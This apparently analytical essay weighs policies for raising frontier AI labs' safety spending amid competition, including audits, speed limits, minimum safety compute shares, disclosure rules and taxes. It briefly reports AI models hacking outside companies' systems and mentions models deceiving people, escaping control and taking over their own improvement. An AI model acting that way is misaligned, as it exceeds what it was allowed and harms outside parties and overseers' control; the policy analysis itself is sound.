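Researchers could learn more by studying models that were already in testing when a rival unexpectedly released a strong one, because a lab can't plan its tests around a release it didn't expect. They would need confidential records from several labs showing how many days each model spent in testing and how research compute was divided each week, using the same definition of safety for every lab.

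To isolate the effect of investors, the study could compare labs that needed outside money soon with labs inside rich parent companies. The results might look like this:

| Type of lab | Testing time without a surprise | Testing time after a surprise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside money soon | 30 days | 18 days | −12 days |
| Has a rich parent company | 30 days | 25 days | −5 days |

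Competition alone would account for the 5 days of testing that both types of lab cut. The other 7 days, cut only by labs that depend on investors, would be the estimated effect of that dependence, provided that the two types would otherwise have reacted alike. Researchers could partly check this assumption by looking at how closely the two types' testing times had moved together before. Repeating the analysis with the share of research compute used for safety would show whether the labs had cut safety work or only hurried it.

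The researchers should analyse surprises from Chinese and American labs separately. If labs cut testing just as much in response to an equally strong American model, a race between nations would be a poor explanation. Even a larger response to Chinese models wouldn't prove that the story of a race caused it, since labs might have commercial reasons to fear a cheap Chinese product more than an American one.

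An experiment could test the effect of the story separately from the facts. Researchers could give lab managers and investors the same facts about a rival's model, and also give a random half of them an article that presents AI as a race with China. The managers would then divide a fixed budget between safety and capabilities, and the investors would say what they would pay for the lab's shares. These answers would be hypothetical, but any difference between the groups would be due to the article or chance.

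The main obstacle is the small number of frontier labs. Suppose testing times typically vary by 20 days from one release to another, and researchers can compare 25 releases that followed a surprise with 25 that didn't. The margin of error would be about 11 days in either direction, so the study could miss a one-week cut in testing. Releases from the same lab also resemble one another, which would make the true margin wider. A study of this size could reliably detect only a large effect of the race on testing.

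## What could raise the safety share?

Governments can act before such a study is done, but they need to know which step in the claim a remedy would affect. A new story about AI would affect beliefs, an audit or a speed limit would affect labs' choices, and a tax or disclosure rule would affect capital. Labs have accepted audits, but these would do little to slow the race. Speed limits would do more, though critics say they would help China.

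### Competing to be safe

Dario Amodei wants labs to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he tries to do this through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

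Amodei offers no figures, but labs do copy one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published policies on dangerous capabilities within a year of Anthropic's first one in 2023. But Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed themselves to lower their safeguards if a rival lacked them, so copying can also weaken safety.

A race to the top on safety needs buyers who can easily compare products and who are themselves protected by the safer one, as car buyers are. In 1997 a European programme called Euro NCAP began publishing crash-test ratings. The Rover 100 got one star out of four, its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within the year. AI customers have no similar rating of how likely a lab's next model is to escape control, and most of the benefit of preventing that would go to other people.

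### Safety as a national interest

Some people present safety as part of winning the race between nations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House in September 2026, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Foreign governments and companies may prefer American AI if they trust it. This argument gives officials a reason to fund tests of Chinese models and protection against theft, but little reason to slow American labs down.

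Chinese leaders also talk about safety as a national interest. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which would let China compete with the United States to be seen as the more responsible power.

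These are signs of official interest, but they don't show how much Chinese labs spend on safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for controlling models' political output as well as for preventing accidents. A Chinese lab could therefore spend heavily on *anquan* without doing much alignment research.

A new story would probably affect laws more than investment. Most investment in labs seems to follow revenue and technical progress, so much of it would continue under a different story. Chinese companies that talked more about AI didn't invest more in it as a result, and talking about safety might not raise safety spending either. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its models broke into another company's systems, not because of a more appealing story about safety.

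But a story that changed voters' minds could make a common rule possible. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. If the movement succeeded, every lab would face the same limit, whether or not its investors believed in a race with China.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

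In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing improvements in AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He calls this "pacing the frontier" and says it doesn't mean halting training. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks labs could make good use of extra time.

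His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside experts, from groups such as the AI evaluator METR, the kind of access its own staff have. They check training methods as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI may progress without checks. Some of this is legally difficult, so they would need help from governments.
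- **Global coordination.** Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own and has begun working with them. In November Amodei outlined a law that would require such evaluators at every frontier lab, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

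Embedded evaluators alone would hardly raise the safety share. Twenty of them at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, about 0.2% of Anthropic's estimated spending in 2025. They could still make a large difference by catching a dangerous model or by checking that a lab was keeping to a limit. None of the five principles in Amodei's outline requires a minimum safety share, so a lab that slowed its capability research could use the spare chips to serve customers rather than to do safety research.

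Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. If alignment is much harder than Amodei thinks, an extra year or two might not be enough.

### The White House accord

Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Gan describes the four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

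1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties or limit on speed and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. It mentions that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

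Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get. A lab could choose a friendly auditor and give it a narrow task.

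Even so, independent checks could help when managers ignore their own staff. Basu describes a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor with access to those warnings could have taken them to the board.

### Why audits don't slow the race

Gan applied the accord to a model of three racing labs and found that it would not slow them down. Audits don't change how much a lab gains from arriving early, so each lab still accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least 8.3%.

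Audits could still reduce the danger by making safety research more productive. If it became 25% more productive and the labs didn't change their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But when the danger is lower, each extra month of delay prevents less of it. The labs would therefore raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66%.

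The model leaves out what auditors do when they find a problem. OpenAI has delayed releasing an AI system because it didn't meet the company's safety standards, and outside auditors might make such delays more common. Gan's result is a good reason not to treat the accord as a limit on the pace of AI development, but it doesn't show that the audits are useless.

### What a minimum safety share could do

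A government could require labs to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic reported using about 6% of its research compute for safety, so that share would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third.

Requiring labs to devote more of their compute to safety may not be enough, even if they comply honestly. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its total compute lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%.

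Part of the reason is that safety research has diminishing returns. In the model, five times as much safety compute makes labs learn only about 1.6 times as fast. The labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which leaves none for customers. They can do this because, in the model, they have no customer income to lose during the race. A real lab has to pay for its computing, so it couldn't do this and would probably speed up less.

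The comparison with 4.1% also makes a speed limit look easier than it is, because a common rule that strict would stretch 18 months of development to about four years. More modest combinations give these results:

| Rule for all three labs | Safety share of compute | Capability research share | Length in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Minimum safety share | 25% | 75% | 16 | 54% |
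| Minimum safety share, research share frozen | 25% | 50% | 18 | about 46% |
| Minimum safety share, research share halved | 25% | 25% | 22 | about 33% |
| Speed limit with at most a year's delay | 5% | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Minimum safety share and the same speed limit | 25% | 7.7% | 30 | about 16% |
| Speed limit with no deadline | 5% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The figures marked "about" come from solving Gan's equations for combinations that the paper doesn't report. If the world can accept only a year's delay, a speed limit alone does about as well as a minimum safety share with research frozen. Combining the two does far better than either alone, because labs learn faster and have longer to learn before the most dangerous stage.

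These numbers all depend on a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe and an assumed return on safety research. The more useful result is that a safety minimum works better if labs can't respond by putting more compute into capabilities.

### One careful lab, or no secrets

In Gan's model of three labs, restraint by one lab lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one lab cuts capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three made the same cut. If one lab makes a milder promise and cuts to 10%, its rivals cut to 46% and the chance of catastrophe is 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule.

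Rivals could even speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab would keep without winning. In the model, a careful lab also can't persuade the others by example, as Amodei hopes to do. His race to the top might work for a practice that requires little of a lab, such as admitting evaluators, but a lab that slows down gives its rivals a direct commercial advantage.

If labs published every capability finding immediately, they would slow down as much as they do under the common rule, without anyone setting a limit. No lab could get ahead, because the others would learn of its discoveries right away. Each lab would also take account of all the danger its research created, because its work would move every lab forward together.

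In practice, publication would fall short of this. A delay of a few months would restore part of the head start, and labs would have reasons to keep their best ideas private. Foreign labs and people who wanted to misuse the findings could also read them. Sharing only safety findings would avoid most of these problems, but labs would still compete on capabilities.

### Moving compute to customers

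Dean and Larsen want labs to slow down by using their chips for something else. In their example, a lab cuts capability research from 66% to 20% of its compute. The 66% includes a small amount of customer use that feeds back into training.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else, including safety research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

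Most of the freed compute goes to customers, who get 2.7 times as much as before. If idle chips and misuse filters kept their old shares, research that doesn't improve capabilities could rise from 4% to 18%. The plan would then greatly raise the safety share, but only if the lab chose to use the compute that way.

Investors might object less to this plan than to a pause, since the lab could sell the extra capacity and pay its computing bills. They would still worry about growth, because customers might not buy 2.7 times as much usage of an older model.

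Research would also slow by a smaller percentage than the cut in compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a lab with 30% as much research compute works about 55% as fast. Gan finds that halving capability research delays the end of an 18-month race by only about four months, because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Dean and Larsen propose that each lab log everything its chips do, so that outsiders can check whether labs are slowing down. A typical entry would give the chip-hours, the chip type, who ran the job, and which model or data it used. The lab would convert different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to separate capability work from everything else. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals, its methods and its estimated error, and an outside auditor would verify them.

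The lab would also describe about 30 of its other research projects, chosen at random, with projects that use more compute more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. A reader would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

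### Who should give up the chips?

A lab that gives more compute to safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two options for a single lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers.

Moving compute from customers to safety doesn't delay new AI models. If a regulator let customers lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, the lab could raise safety's share of compute to 14.8% by reducing customers' share to 35.2%. Customers would lose 22% of their compute but a smaller share of the value, because the model assumes that they give up the least valuable uses first.

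Doing more of the safety research early works better than keeping its share constant, because early discoveries protect against more of the danger still to come. With good timing, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the 51% figure by less than one percentage point.

Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the lab would free up once it finished the research. Whether taking compute from research or from customers removes more danger for the same loss of service therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use. Taking a little more compute from customers removes 0.084 units of danger for each unit of service they lose. Taking it from research removes 0.062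 units for the same loss if customers could use all the freed chips, but 0.111 if they could use none. The two sources are equally effective if customers would end up with 63.5% of the lab's compute.

The answer also changes if a lab puts more than about 64% of its compute into capability research, because a small cut to that research then causes less delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers, and concludes that capability research is the better source of compute for safety. The answer for a real lab is less certain, because that 73% also includes safety research and other internal work, and Epoch AI estimated that all research took only about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025.

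The regulator in this model can fix how much compute goes to capabilities. A real rule that set only a minimum for safety would let the lab decide which other teams gave up compute, and a lab afraid of losing to its rivals would have a reason to protect its capability research.

### Disclosure to investors

Dean and Larsen propose that labs first publish how they use compute in the safety documents that SB 53, a California law, already requires. Labs would later report the same figures in financial disclosures, where false statements carry real liability. That liability would give chief executives and boards a strong reason to check the figures before signing.

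Disclosure could lower the safety share if investors see safety as a cost. A shareholder who learned that a rival spent half as much might ask why the lab couldn't do the same. But in Wen and Guo's study of Chinese companies, long-term investors sold shares in companies that talked a lot about AI and invested little in it. Investors who could see safety spending might also punish labs that promised safety but spent little on it. The investors in the study were protecting their own returns, though, and that motive is weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people.

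Customers, insurers and lawmakers would also see the figures. A legislature can't enforce a minimum safety share until labs report their shares, so disclosure may do more to prepare for such a rule than to change investors' minds.

Keeping a lab private wouldn't remove the pressure. In September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

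### Subsidies and taxes

A subsidy could make safety research cheaper for labs. Suppose a lab spends $300 million a year on it and the government offers to pay half. If the lab then raises its spending to $400 million, the government pays $200 million for an extra $100 million of research. Paying half of only the increase would cost $50 million, but would reward labs that had neglected safety before. Either version would encourage labs to relabel product work as safety research.

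Subsidies can also backfire in a race. In a 2023 model of competing AI developers, Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often made the world less safe. A grant for safety frees some of the lab's own money, which it can spend on speed.

A tax could slow investment and pay for safety research outside the labs. A 1% tax on the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI in the United States in 2026 would raise $5.8 billion, about 33 times the $175 million of outside safety funding counted earlier. The field might struggle to spend that much well, because it has few experienced researchers.

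A tax that made chips more expensive wouldn't necessarily raise the safety share. Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive compute makes evenly matched developers safer only if extra spending improves performance faster than it improves safety. Gan cites Guerreiro and colleagues, who show that taxes are not enough when developers disagree about the risk. A lab that thinks disaster is very unlikely may pay the tax and continue, which is one reason to prefer a direct limit.

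### Would a domestic rule help China?

The most serious objection to a domestic rule is that American labs would obey it while Chinese labs caught up. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in compute. Amodei accepts limits on American labs only as far as their lead allows.

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. An audit takes little compute. Safety research needn't delay new models if it uses chips that would otherwise serve customers, although some of those customers might switch to a Chinese competitor. The objection is strongest against limits on capability research, because they do slow development.

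By Parrack's estimate, a leading American lab that halved its research compute would still have 1.75 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. A cut from 66% to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would leave it with only 1.06 times as much. That would eliminate nearly all of the American advantage in research compute, but not the few months' lead that American models already have.

A domestic rule could therefore halve capability research and still leave American labs some lead over Chinese ones. A cut as deep as Dean and Larsen's would be safer if China agreed to slow down too. The remaining lead would be larger if Chinese labs depend heavily on copying American models, and smaller if they can steal a finished model. Export controls and better security would protect that lead.

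A rule that covered only democracies would also be weak because it wouldn't bind other countries. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, its governance must extend beyond one alliance. It proposes a United Nations process to work out how to verify limits on AI, drawing on arms control between hostile countries. Under this proposal, an international body would eventually have authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

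Neither the US nor China seems likely to accept such a body soon. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump refused wider cooperation despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could warn each side about an accident, but for an agreement to slow down, each would also need to know how much compute the other's labs used for capability research.
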